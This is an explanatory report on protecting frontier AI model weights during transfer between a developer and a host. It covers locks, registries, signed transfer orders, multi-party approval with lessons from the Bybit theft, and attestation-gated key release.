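A registry's database determines who controls a domain name, so the thief who took perl.com lost control of it once the registry corrected the entry. No record can determine who controls model weights in this way, because a copy runs equally well whoever is listed as the holder. A lock on weights therefore has to act on something a copier needs, which in practice means permission to read the files, a network route out, or the decryption key.

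The easiest place to put a lock is the storage system. Developer A can set a rule that only the system serving the model to customers may read the checkpoint. This blocks an engineer with broad access, or an intruder using her account. But the rule doesn't protect copies stored elsewhere, such as on a researcher's laptop or in a forgotten backup, and an administrator can usually change it.

A network lock allows the storage machines to connect only to approved addresses. RAND's catalogue of measures for protecting weights recommends a control of this kind, restricting network access for transfers to authorised users. The lock can stop someone from copying weights to an unapproved address even if they have permission to read the files. It can't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and some network route has to stay open so that customers can receive the model's answers.

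A lock on the key covers every encrypted copy, wherever it is. Developer A has to freeze the list of machines that may receive the key rather than have its key service refuse all requests, because its own servers need the key whenever they restart. Existing servers keep working, but nobody can add Host B's servers to the list until an authorised person lifts the lock. Freezing the list does not affect keys that have already left the service.

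Developer A would probably want all three, but it should reverse some of the choices that suit domain names. If an approver doesn't answer, the transfer should fail. Lifting the lock should be harder than logging in and should take a different person from the one who requests the transfer. A waiting period also makes more sense for weights than for domain names. ICANN plans to remove its procedure for changes of holder, which can lock a name for 60 days, and OpenSRS welcomes the removal because the procedure burdens customers. But Developer A moves frontier weights rarely and with plenty of notice, so it could block all transfers for three days after any change to its list of approvers, as long as somebody reviews the change in that time.

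### Model locking

Developer A controls all of these locks, so it can remove them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger version called model locking, in which a developer cannot deploy or transfer its own model without a third party's consent. Model locking is part of the paper's plan for an international system that could pause the training of dangerous AI.

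In this scheme, a secure processor would sit between each AI chip and the outside world and control everything that goes in or out. Large models are spread over many chips, and the processor would encrypt any piece of the weights that left its chip. Developer A's researchers could still train and test the model on those machines. To run it anywhere else, they would need a decryption key from an oversight body, which might be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators. The body could split its authority over decryption, so that several parties have to agree before anyone can decrypt the weights.

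Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that model locking "does not prevent misuse by the training lab itself", because the lab can run the model internally without asking permission. Locking also requires new or adapted chips, which would need one to five years of research, according to an estimate they take from earlier work by Scher and Thiergart. Governments would have to require developers to use such chips for high-risk training, and inspectors would have to check that they did.

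A model trained on today's chips would have no such lock, and neither would a copy that someone decrypted before the rule took effect. The oversight body would also hold keys to many developers' models, which would make it a target for thieves and for governments that want the weights. The scheme would protect the weights after a transfer only if Host B's chips were also locked and kept the key inside, because giving Host B a key that works on ordinary machines would end the protection.

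### What a model registry could record

A good record would show who is supposed to have a copy, although it can't prevent copying. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments keep national databases of frontier models. Developers would register a model before deploying it publicly and review the entry twice a year. Businesses that use a frontier model would have to check that it was registered, and governments could fine developers a percentage of their turnover for not complying. The entries would be confidential, and the proposal involves no licences.

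The suggested entries cover the developer, the model's size and architecture, the computation and data used in training, evaluation results, and the security standards that protect the model. They don't record who holds copies of the weights, which is understandable because their purpose is to show governments what models exist and what those models can do. Developer A could therefore give the checkpoint to Host B without changing its entry. Timing is also a problem, because a host usually needs the weights before the public launch, when there may be no entry yet.

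A custody registry would need to record the hash of each manifest, every authorised holder and location, the date of each transfer, and whether the previous holder has deleted its copy. The EU's code of practice already calls for developers to keep an internal list of devices and locations for unreleased weights, and RAND recommends a central inventory of models in use. Extending such lists to other organisations would be new for AI, but biology has a precedent in the US Federal Select Agent Program. McKernon and colleagues describe the program's national database, which lists organisations that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins and records who has access to them. Laboratories can grow more of a pathogen, so the program faces a similar copying problem. It relies on inspections and background checks as well as the database.

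A cloud company could use a custody registry to check whether a new customer is an authorised holder of the checkpoint it wants to run. This might catch a careless thief, but a thief could evade the check by changing a single weight slightly, which would give the file a completely different hash and leave the model working as before. Anyone who broke into the registry would also learn where to find every copy, so the registry would need about as much protection as the weights. It seems more useful for finding out which authorised copies still exist when a contract ends than for detecting stolen ones.

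### When a repository name changes hands

Any such record also has to identify the model, and a name is an unreliable way to do that. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, demonstrated this in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) using Hugging Face, a website where people publish AI models. Each model's address there consists of the author's name and the model's name. When an author deleted an account, someone else could register the same author name and put a different model at the old address.

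Unit 42 looked for abandoned names that other services still relied on and found some in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. It registered them and uploaded models containing code that would connect back to its own computers. When the researchers deployed those models from the catalogues, as a customer might, the code ran and gave them access to the environment that hosted the models. After Unit 42 reported the problem, Google began scanning daily for abandoned models.

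A legitimate change of ownership can create the same vulnerability. When an author transfers a model to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. If the original author later deletes their account and a stranger registers the name, the stranger can publish a different model at the old address. Software that still uses the old address will then download the stranger's files without warning.

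All of these models were public, so nobody lost secret weights. The danger was to the recipients, who trusted a name and got someone else's files. Unit 42 advised users to specify the exact version they want, which on Hugging Face has an identifier derived from its contents, or to keep their own verified copy. Developer A and Host B should likewise identify the checkpoint by the hash of its manifest, because a label like "the latest release" can refer to different files at different times.

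### An authorization code for Developer A

No frontier developer has publicly said that it uses authorization codes or transfer locks of this kind for its weights. RAND's catalogue recommends hashes and signatures for checking that weights are intact, but it doesn't list transfer codes or locks. Some developers may have equivalent controls under other names, since a key service that refuses unknown machines already serves part of the same purpose. The design below combines known parts and doesn't describe any company's practice.

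Developer A could copy the domain system directly by generating a random code, giving it to Host B, and releasing the checkpoint to whoever presents it. The code would be a bearer secret, meaning that it works for anyone who has it. An intruder who read Host B's email and used the code first would receive the checkpoint.

A quick notice wouldn't help much. For a domain name, the holder has several days to object. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the whole checkpoint would take

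(2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. A warning that arrives after 10 minutes leaves 17 for someone to read it, understand it and stop the copy. If the encrypted files went ahead days earlier, only the key remains to be sent, and that takes less than a second.

Developer A can instead name the recipient in the authorization. In domain transfers today, the new registrar uses a code to pull the domain over. Leap of Faith Financial Services, which commented on the GNSO's report, wanted a "push-based" system, in which the current holder sends the domain to a chosen recipient. According to ICANN (2025), the company complained that the working group had dismissed the idea. The case for pushing is stronger with weights, because Developer A has to send the files anyway and knows who should get them.

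The authorization then becomes a signed order, a short document that describes one transfer:

| Field | Example | Purpose of the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manifest hash | SHA-256 hash of the list of 400 files | Identifies the exact checkpoint |
| Recipient's public key | A key that Host B created for this transfer | Ensures that only Host B can decrypt what it receives |
| Destination | Host B's data centre in Norway | Limits where the weights may go |
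| Purpose | Serving paying customers, no further training | Records what Host B may do with the model |
| Expiry | 13 November 2026, 18:00 UTC | Makes an old order useless |
| Single-use number | 128 random bits | Prevents a second use |

Developer A signs all the fields together, so changing any of them invalidates the signature. (The next section discusses who should sign.) The code should expire no later than the legal clearance does. Much of this already exists in ordinary software. For example, the JSON Web Token, a common format for signed login credentials, has standard fields for the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique identifier.

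Public keys can encrypt as well as check signatures, and only the matching private key can undo the encryption. The sender therefore encrypts the checkpoint's key with the recipient's public key. In an example with very small numbers, Host B publishes the pair (55, 7) and keeps the number 3 secret. If the checkpoint's key is 8, Developer A raises 8 to the power 7, which gives 2,097,152, divides by 55, and sends the remainder, 2. Host B raises 2 to the power 3 and gets 8 back. An eavesdropper sees only the 2. Real systems use far larger numbers and add random padding.

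When Host B submits the order, Developer A's key service checks the signature, the expiry and the single-use number, and confirms that no lock is in place. It then finds the key for the checkpoint with that manifest hash, encrypts it with the public key in the order, and sends the result. Every checkpoint needs its own key, because if Developer A had used one key for several checkpoints, an order for the approved model would also unlock an older checkpoint from before safety training.

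### How the order holds up against attack

An attacker, or Host B itself, could attempt a replay by submitting a used order again. The key service refuses because it has already recorded the order's single-use number. It has to record the number before it sends the key, and if the service runs on several machines, they need a shared list. Otherwise someone could use the same order on two machines at once. Replay is a risk after the contract ends, even if the key goes to the same recipient. If Host B has deleted its key as promised but kept the encrypted files, a replayed order would give it custody of the weights again.

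Once Developer A has signed the order, changing the recipient's public key invalidates the signature. But if an intruder controls the email account from which Host B sends its public key, he can send his own key instead, and Developer A will sign an order that delivers the weights to him. Developer A should therefore confirm the key through another channel, for instance by calling a known person at Host B and comparing the key's hash aloud.

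The key also doesn't show where Host B keeps the private half. If Host B copies the private half from Norway to Japan, the order looks the same to the key service. Enforcing the destination requires evidence from the machines themselves. Nothing in the order can enforce the purpose, and the purpose field mainly helps Developer A show later what Host B agreed to.

Host B can use the hashes in the manifest to detect a file replaced in transit, and the hash in the order to detect a replaced manifest. A swap before signing is harder to catch, because the person who signs sees a 64-character hash and can't tell by looking whether it belongs to the approved checkpoint or to one without safety training. The signing software should look up the hash in Developer A's own inventory and show the model's name and version, and the people who maintain that inventory shouldn't also request transfers.

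Phishing means tricking people into handing over secrets, often through a fake message or website. A bearer code is an ideal target because it is all a thief needs. The signed order contains no such secret. An attacker who obtains it from Host B learns which model is moving and where, which is worth keeping confidential, but he can't decrypt the key that Developer A sends in response.

An attacker would have to steal Host B's private key or get Developer A to sign an order containing the attacker's key. The second may well be easier. The attacker could pose as Host B's project manager, say that the old key has expired, attach a new one, and ask for a corrected order before the weekend. If one employee can sign the order alone and believes the message, the attacker gets an order that passes every check.

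## Approval by more than one person

Under multi-party approval, an action goes ahead only if at least m of n named people agree to it. With a 2-of-3 rule, any two of Developer A's three approvers can authorise the transfer to Host B, so an attacker who fools only one of them can't get it authorised. The person who requests the transfer shouldn't count as an approver, because otherwise a 2-of-3 rule would need only one other person's agreement.

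To require approval from at least m people, a company can use software that counts approvals or cryptography that prevents fewer than m people from producing a working key or signature. The two methods differ mainly in who can get around the requirement.

### Software that counts approvals

In an approval workflow, an engineer submits a request, and the software holds it until enough approvers agree. Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched such a service, Multi-party approval, in June 2025, and presented it as a way to stop anyone from making a critical change alone (AWS, 2025). If enough approvers agree, the service carries out the action automatically. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, a request stays open for 24 hours and silence counts as a rejection, whereas under the rule for domain name transfers it counts as approval.

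Developer A couldn't use this service for most transfers, because it covers only a fixed list of operations. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists some operations in a backup service and some in a service for payment keys. Developer A could require approval before anyone restores a protected backup of the checkpoint, but not before someone copies the checkpoint from ordinary storage.

Google's equivalent gives people temporary permissions instead of carrying out an action for them. According to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, an administrator can require two successive levels of approval, with up to five approvals at each, and the permission expires after a set time. Developer A could use this to ensure that nobody has standing permission to read the checkpoint. But an engineer who receives the permission for an hour can do anything it allows in that time, including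 copying the files somewhere other than Host B. Approving a person's access is therefore weaker than approving a specific transfer.

The same tool can require engineers to get approval before they remove a lock. Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* explains how to do this for liens, which are settings that block the deletion of a cloud project. Developer A could do the same for its transfer locks.

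Whoever controls the workflow software can override it. Someone who can edit its database can mark a request as approved, and an administrator who already has permission to read the checkpoint never needs to submit a request. The customer also has to trust the cloud company that runs the service.

### Keys that no one person holds

Secret sharing splits a key into n pieces, called shares, so that any m of them can rebuild it. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the checkpoint's key is 8 and Developer A wants a 2-of-3 rule. It picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

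y = 8 + 3x.

The three approvers get the points on the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, where y is 11, 14 and 17. Any two of them can find the key. For example, the line rises by 6 between (1, 11) and (3, 17), or 3 per step, so at x = 0 it is at 8, which is the key. An approver with only one point can't find the key, because lines through that point can have any value at x = 0. Real systems work with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key. A 3-of-5 rule uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

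Microsoft uses Shamir's method in a hardware security module that it rents to cloud customers. According to Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview*, the customer creates at least three key pairs and decides how many are needed to decrypt the module's recovery file. In Microsoft's example, four employees each hold a key and any two can decrypt the file, although the company recommends requiring at least three. The holders should keep their keys offline, in safes in different places. Microsoft can't recover the file, so a customer who loses too many keys may be unable to rebuild the module after a disaster. The rule applies to recovery, not to each use of the keys stored in the module, so it wouldn't require two people to approve every transfer.

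Secret sharing is vulnerable when the approvers combine their shares, because the whole key then exists on one computer. Anyone who controls that computer can copy the key and use it later without the approvers. Threshold signatures avoid this problem because each approver computes part of a signature and nobody ever assembles the key.

In the earlier RSA example, Developer A published the pair (33, 3), kept the number 7 secret, and signed a hash of 4 with the signature 16. Suppose it now splits the 7 into two shares, giving 3 to one approver and 4 to another. The first raises the hash to the power 3, which gives 64, and divides by 33 to get a remainder of 31. The second raises it to the power 4, which gives 256 and a remainder of 25. Multiplying the two remainders gives 775, and dividing that by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, the same signature as before. This works because multiplying powers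 of the same number adds their exponents. Neither approver has revealed a share, and Host B checks the signature as it would check one from a single signer. This version needs both approvers. Versions for rules such as 3-of-5 combine the idea with shares like Shamir's, and all real schemes use very large random shares.

No administrator can forge an approval under either method, but both can be bypassed. Whoever generated the key before splitting it may have kept a copy, although some schemes create the shares without anybody having the whole key. An administrator of Developer A's key service might also replace the public key the service uses to check signatures, then approve orders with her own key. And if too many people lose their shares, nobody can sign anything, not even the company's owner. Under a 3-of-5 rule, this happens once three people lose theirs.

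Developer A might do best with a simpler arrangement, in which each approver signs the transfer order with a separate key and the key service counts the valid signatures. Nobody can create a missing signature by editing a database, and the signatures show who consented, which a threshold signature usually doesn't. The list of approvers' public keys then needs as much protection as the signing keys.

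### What Anthropic and the standards say

Anthropic called for multi-party authorization in *Frontier Model Security* (2023). Under this system, nobody has permanent access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access must ask a coworker and give a business reason to receive it for a limited time. Anthropic argued that even young AI companies without large resources could do this, and said it was putting these controls in place itself.

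*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to model weights has to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

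Anthropic placed "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of its security standard, and defined them to include anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process weights. Those are the people who use the two-party control, so Anthropic doesn't claim that its safeguards would stop one of them from stealing the weights. As of the May 2025 report, it was also still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. These details may have changed since.

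Anthropic described access to weights inside the company, not approval of transfers to others. For models that run on other companies' machines, it says its partners must have equivalent controls, including "access approval controls for model deployments". Anthropic doesn't say how many people must approve sending a copy to a partner.

Control AC-3(2) in NIST's catalogue of security controls calls for dual authorization for privileged commands or other actions. Each organisation chooses which commands and actions to cover, so a developer could comply without applying the rule to transfers. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, and advises organisations to consider the risk of delay when public safety requires an immediate response.

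In its rules on approval by more than one person, the SL5 Task Force's draft emphasises operations that involve protected models or the keys to them. Either approval software or split keys can enforce these rules. At least one of the people who authorise an operation on weights must be a custodian with SenL-5 clearance, the highest of five levels. Custodians go through interviews and reference checks, repeat the screening every 13 months, and accept some restrictions after leaving the job. The draft also requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the secure rooms that house the systems.

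The Task Force argues for dual authorization partly because private companies can't investigate their staff as thoroughly as a government can. But its rule for weights doesn't require the second person to be a custodian. If that person would sign anything the custodian asks for, requiring their approval adds little protection.

The documents from AWS, Google and Microsoft are instructions for customers. They show what Developer A could buy, but they aren't evidence of how those companies guard their own models.

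### How much each approver adds

Some simple arithmetic shows what multi-party approval can achieve. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling any given approver, and that success with one makes success with another no more likely. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the attacker needs exactly two approvers or all three, and the probability is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The next table adds a 0.1% chance of a single event that deceives every approver, such as a false display on the page they all use. It shows the results for several rules, along with the chance that enough approvers respond if each is available 90% of the time. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

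| Rule | Attack succeeds, approvers independent | Attack succeeds, with a 0.1% shared risk | Enough approvers respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One approver | 0.01 | 0.0110 | 90% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 81% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 | 97.2% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 99.1% |

Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 approval makes a successful attack about 30 times less likely if the approvers are independent, but only about a fifth less likely with the shared risk. Once Developer A has a few approvers, removing what they have in common, such as the same approval page, laptop administrator or manager, helps more than adding people.

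Spare approvers matter because a 2-of-2 rule fails almost one time in five when somebody is asleep, ill or on holiday, and people who keep missing deadlines will want a way around it. On these figures, under the SL5 rule, a company with a single custodian can get approval at most 90% of the time, however many other approvers it has. A second custodian would raise that limit to 99%.

Approvers can also leave the company or stop answering. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes a feature for sending test requests, so that customers can find unreachable approvers before they need them. An administrator can also lock a company out by mistakenly requiring more approvals than there are people in the approving group. Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager* warns that requests will stay stuck in this case.

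### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by deceiving all the necessary approvers at once. Bybit kept a large amount of Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a "cold wallet", an account used for storage rather than daily business. Moving money out required signatures from three people, who reviewed and approved transactions in Safe{Wallet}, a web application run by another company. The three approved what looked like a routine transfer to the exchange's everyday wallet. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reported that more than 401,000 Ether disappeared, in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, written for the security company NCC Group.

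The attack had begun 17 days earlier at Safe, the company behind the application. Safe investigated with the security firm Mandiant, and The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports their findings. A developer at Safe, one of the few with high-level access, downloaded a project disguised as a stock-investment simulator, which compromised the developer's laptop. The attackers then stole temporary credentials that got them past the multi-factor login on Safe's cloud account. The security firm Sygnia, which investigated for Bybit, found that they were inside the account from 5 to 17 February and kept to the developer's working hours to avoid notice, according to Cybersecurity News' *Bybit Hack*.

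On 19 February, the attackers replaced a script that ran on Safe's web page. The forensic findings quoted by Richardson (2025), in *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet*, put the change at 15:29:25 UTC. Rivas and colleagues worked out what the new script did:

1. It checked whether the page was handling Bybit's wallet. Other customers' transactions went through normally.
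2. When one of Bybit's signers went to approve a transaction, it saved a copy of the real one and substituted another.
3. It sent the substitute to the signer's wallet, the device or program that produces the signature.
4. It attached the resulting signature to the saved copy, so that the next signer would again see a routine transfer.

Bybit's cold wallet was a small program on the Ethereum network that stored the address of the code governing it. The substitute transaction moved no money, but it replaced that address with the address of the attackers' own code, which let them empty the wallet without any more signatures. Sygnia found that the attackers put clean files back on Safe's server two minutes after the transaction went through, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. Investigators attribute the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking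 group.

All three signers and their signatures were genuine. Ethereum counted the signatures, so nobody at Bybit or Safe could have faked an approval by editing a database. Bybit's multi-party approval was stronger than an ordinary workflow, but it still failed because the signers all relied on the same web page to see what they were approving. Two more signers using that page would probably have approved the transaction too.

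The signers had a chance to notice the substitution, because their wallets received the substitute transaction while the web page showed the real one. Some hardware wallets can display the fields of such a transaction, while others ask the user to sign unreadable data. Rivas and colleagues don't establish which kind Bybit used. Even on a wallet that displayed the fields, the signers would have seen long strings of characters and an operation code that had changed from 0 to 1. The substitute also imitated a token transfer similar to one Bybit had made on 14 January. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers "blind-signed", trusting the web page without carefully checking the data, and argue that companies should expect people to do this.

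Software could have caught the fraud more reliably. According to the NCC analysis, the signatures stored on Safe's server didn't match the transaction on the page, and Safe later added a check for such mismatches. Rivas and colleagues also suggest that Bybit could have used an internal service to test every transaction against fixed rules. A rule that allowed only simple transfers to Bybit's own wallets would have rejected the substituted transaction. The signers would have had to wait for the result before signing, because the wallet required only their signatures and the attackers submitted the signed transaction to Ethereum themselves.

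### Independent checks on a transfer of weights

An intruder could deceive all three of Developer A's approvers by taking control of the internal web page where they review transfer orders. The page would show Host B's name and the approved checkpoint, but the order it sends for signature would contain the intruder's public key. Once all three approvers signed, the key service would find three valid signatures, and the intruder could decrypt the weights.

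To prevent this, each approver should see the order on a device that doesn't depend on that web page. The device should read the order itself and display at least the recipient, the hash of the recipient's public key and the manifest hash, in a form a person can understand. It should then sign exactly what it displayed. A phone app that fetches its description of the order from the same server as the web page wouldn't help, because an intruder on the server could falsify both.

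The approvers also need expected values to compare with the display, so they should divide the phone call to Host B and the inventory look-up among themselves. If all three copy the values from the same chat message, their checks are not independent.

They should compare the whole hash. Many people look only at the first few characters, but a hash written in the usual way has 16 possibilities for each character, so the first eight allow

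16^8 ≈ 4.3 billion

combinations. An attacker can generate key pairs by computer until one has a hash that starts with the same eight characters as Host B's. Matching all 64 is out of reach. To make a full comparison less tedious, the device could show the hash as 24 words from a fixed list of 2,048, which two people can read to each other over the phone.

The key service can also refuse any order whose recipient key isn't on a list of approved keys for Host B. Unlike Bybit's hypothetical rule-checking service, the key service can't be bypassed, because it has the key that the recipient needs. Different people should maintain the list and approve the orders, because otherwise one deception could defeat both checks. These checks establish that the order names Host B's key, but not that Host B's staff will handle the weights honestly.

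### Collusion, habit and impersonation

Two dishonest approvers can defeat a 2-of-3 rule without any technical fault, because their signatures are valid. The clearest sign of collusion is a transfer that matches no contract. Somebody outside the group of approvers should therefore compare the key service's log with the company's list of agreed transfers, ideally before the service releases the key. Another sign is the same two people repeatedly approving each other's requests.

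Choosing approvers at random makes collusion harder. Suppose Developer A has ten eligible approvers, two of whom are working with a dishonest requester. A requester who can choose who reviews the order will choose those two. If software picks two approvers at random instead, the chance of getting that pair is 1 in 45, or about 2%. He could keep cancelling and resubmitting the request until the software picks them, so a run of cancelled requests should raise an alarm. Random selection also lowers availability back to the 81% of a 2-of-2 rule, because both of the chosen people have to respond.

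Approvers should also come from different parts of the company. An engineer isn't an independent check if rejecting a transfer means refusing her own manager. Microsoft similarly advises that the people who hold its recovery keys have separate roles and work in different places.

Honest approvers tend to stop reading requests when they handle many and almost never see a bad one. Signs of this in the logs can include approvals that arrive seconds after the request, or an approver who has never refused anything. Transfers of frontier weights are rare, which should help, but the same staff may also handle daily requests from researchers who need temporary access. A developer could use a separate procedure for transfers so that they don't look like routine requests.

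A lab could test its approvers by sending them deliberately faulty transfer orders, such as one that names an old checkpoint, and seeing who objects. AWS's test requests show only that approvers are reachable, not that they read what they approve. Google lets administrators require a reason for each approval, which slows approvers down a little, though they may soon start pasting the same reason every time.

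An attacker can also pretend to be someone the approvers trust. Software can imitate a person's voice from recordings and put a false face on a live video call. An approver might get a call from someone who seems to be the chief executive and says that Host B is waiting and the usual system is down. The warning signs are that the caller made contact first, is in a hurry and wants to skip the normal procedure. Developer A can make such calls much less useful by never accepting a spoken instruction as an approval. If a conversation is necessary, the approver should hang up and dial a number already on file.

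The caller may instead pose to the help desk as an approver who has lost her security key and ask for a replacement, which the caller can then use to sign as her. An approval soon after a key replacement or password reset is therefore suspicious. Developer A already blocks transfers for three days after any change to the list of approvers. It could also block them for three days after a key is replaced, and notify the other approvers.

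### Emergency access and administrators

Many approval systems let selected staff skip approval in an emergency. Google's list of uses for its service includes letting responders act without waiting for approval. The exception is reasonable when a website is down, but an attacker who uses it doesn't need to deceive any approvers. Using the permission when there is no emergency is the obvious sign of abuse, so every use should alert all the approvers immediately and prompt a review afterwards.

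Developer A may have to stop a transfer of weights within minutes, and one person should be able to do that alone by restoring the lock. Starting a transfer is almost never so urgent. If Host B has to wait a day for the checkpoint, customers may be annoyed and Developer A may lose some revenue, but Developer A cannot recover a copy that reaches a thief. Developer A can therefore allow emergency access for repairs to its other systems but not for releasing checkpoint keys.

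An administrator who can change the list of approvers doesn't need an exception. She can replace two of the three approvers with accounts she controls, approve the transfer and put the original names back. Google Cloud's *View, update, and delete entitlements in Privileged Access Manager* says that administrators can't change the number of required approvals while a request is pending, but they can change who the approvers are, even for pending requests. By contrast, in AWS's service, a change to an active team's members or threshold takes effect only if the team approves it.

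Protecting the list of approvers isn't enough if an administrator can log in as them. Until February 2026, an administrator of AWS's login system could impersonate approvers by resetting their credentials. AWS (2026) now emails a six-digit code to the approver's registered address, and the vote counts only if the approver enters the code within 10 minutes. This gives little protection if the same administrator also runs the company's email. Personal signing keys stored in hardware are safer if administrators can't enrol new ones on their own.

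The sign of such an attack is a change to the approvers or their credentials between the request and the approval, even if someone later reverses the change. Developer A should log these changes in a system that its administrators can't edit. Its key service could also use the list of approvers from when the request arrived, and cancel the request if anyone changes the list before the service releases the key.

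If only the approvers can change the list of approvers, departures can leave too few of them to act. For example, if three members of a 3-of-5 team leave the company before they are replaced, the remaining two can't approve a transfer or appoint successors. The team should therefore vote on a replacement as soon as someone gives notice.

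## Verifying the recipient's hardware before releasing the decryption key

A signed transfer order doesn't establish which machine holds Host B's private key or what software that machine runs. An engineer at Host B could copy the private key to a laptop, request the checkpoint's decryption key from there, and decrypt all 400 files onto a drive. With remote attestation, the receiving machine must send signed evidence about its hardware and software, and Developer A's key service checks that evidence before releasing the decryption key.

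Host B has no custody of the encrypted files until it gets the key, so Developer A needs to authorise the key's release. This is much easier to control than a 2 TB copy, because a single service makes the decision and can decide again whenever a server restarts. However, encrypted copies may remain in many places for years, and one leaked key makes all of them readable.

### Account credentials and machine evidence

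A key service that checks only account credentials, such as a password or digital certificate, will release the key to any machine that presents them, without evidence of what the machine will do with the key.

Attestation has the opposite weakness, because it identifies the hardware and software but not the customer. Suppose an attacker goes to another cloud company, rents a server with the same chips as Host B's, and starts Developer A's approved software on it. The attestation evidence would be genuine, and the attacker would have the model running on a machine he chose. A careful key service therefore requires both the right account and the right machine.

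The machine requesting the key is usually a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software so that several can share one server. The server's operator can normally read a virtual machine's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory and blocks the operator's software from accessing it. Engineers call any such hardware-isolated area a trusted execution environment.

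As a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor computes a measurement, a hash that covers the software it loads. It builds the hash up in steps, so that every component affects the final value. In a simplified version, each component has a number. For each one, the processor multiplies the running total by 10, adds the component's number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. If the firmware is 12, the operating system 34 and the model server 56, the total goes from 0 to 12, and then:

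12 × 10 + 34 = 154, remainder 57

57 × 10 + 56 = 626, remainder 44.

If someone alters the operating system so that its number becomes 35, the final value is 54 instead of 44. A real system uses a function such as SHA-256 instead of this arithmetic.

The processor signs the measurement with a private key tied to that chip, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the key. Developer A can then check the signed measurement remotely, provided it trusts the manufacturer to make sound chips and to certify only its own chips' keys.

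### NVIDIA's reference design

NVIDIA has published a reference design for running a proprietary model on machines that someone else operates. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the sequence. With Developer A as the model provider and Host B as the operator, it goes like this:

1. Developer A builds the guest image, which is all the software that will run inside the virtual machine, and signs it. It encrypts the model, writes a policy for releasing the key, and puts both key and policy in a key service.
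2. Host B sets up the server's firmware and operating system, assigns GPUs (the chips that do most of the model's calculations) to the virtual machine, and switches them to confidential-computing mode.
3. Host B starts a confidential virtual machine from Developer A's image.
4. A verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. A program inside the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPUs, along with the measurements of the image, and binds all of it to that number.
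5. The verifier compares the evidence with the values it expects and with the policy.
6. The key broker, the part of the key service that handles requests, confirms who is asking and what the verifier concluded.
7. The broker sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the model inside protected memory and begins to accept customers' requests.

Host B runs the computers, but Developer A chooses the software that handles the weights. The random number prevents anyone from replaying old evidence, because that evidence contains an old number.

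According to NVIDIA, the verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or measurements, disabled security features, GPUs in an unapproved state, and evidence that depends on revoked certificates. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the system must "fail closed", meaning that it withholds the key if there is any mismatch. The key must also stay out of storage that the host can see. The service should log its decisions but not the key, the weights or customers' prompts, which would make the log worth stealing. Developer A doesn't have to buy a particular product, because NVIDIA accepts any system that produces equivalent evidence and enforces an equivalent policy.

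NVIDIA places the keys in an "on-prem" key service, meaning one on a company's own premises. If the service ran in Host B's building under Host B's administrators, those administrators might be able to edit the policy or copy the keys, so Developer A would want to run the service itself and keep the keys in a hardware security module.

NVIDIA also calls attestation the point where "the business agreement becomes enforceable", but attestation can enforce only the terms that a machine can check. For example, if the approved image can serve customers but contains no training program, Host B can't fine-tune the model inside it, which partly enforces the purpose that Developer A wrote into the transfer order. But no measurement can show whether Host B has received a secret court order.

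### Two requests from Host B

Suppose two of Host B's servers ask for the key on 10 November 2026. The first runs Developer A's image unchanged, and the second runs a copy of the image to which an engineer at Host B has added a debugging tool. The table gives only the first four characters of each measurement.

| What the verifier checks | Developer A's policy | First server | Second server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
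| Account | Host B's | Match | Match |
| Random number | The one just issued | Match | Match |
| Processor | Approved firmware, memory encryption on | Match | Match |
| GPUs | Approved firmware, confidential mode on | Match | Match |
| Image measurement | 7c1e | 7c1e | b90f |
| Result | | Key released | Key refused |

The engineer may have had an innocent reason, but the verifier can't distinguish a harmless debugging tool from one that writes the weights to disk. Host B has to restart the server with the approved image or ask Developer A to approve the new one.

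Security updates are subject to the same check. When Developer A fixes a flaw in the image, the measurement changes, and no server can start the new version until Developer A adds the new measurement to the policy. Developer A should then remove the old measurement. Otherwise, an intruder at Host B could start the old, flawed image and still receive the key.

An attacker might also contact the key service from an ordinary computer, pass the random number to one of Host B's genuine servers, and return that server's evidence as his own. To defeat this attack, each server can create a new key pair in protected memory when it starts and include the public key in its signed evidence. The key service encrypts the checkpoint's key with that public key, so only the genuine server can decrypt it.

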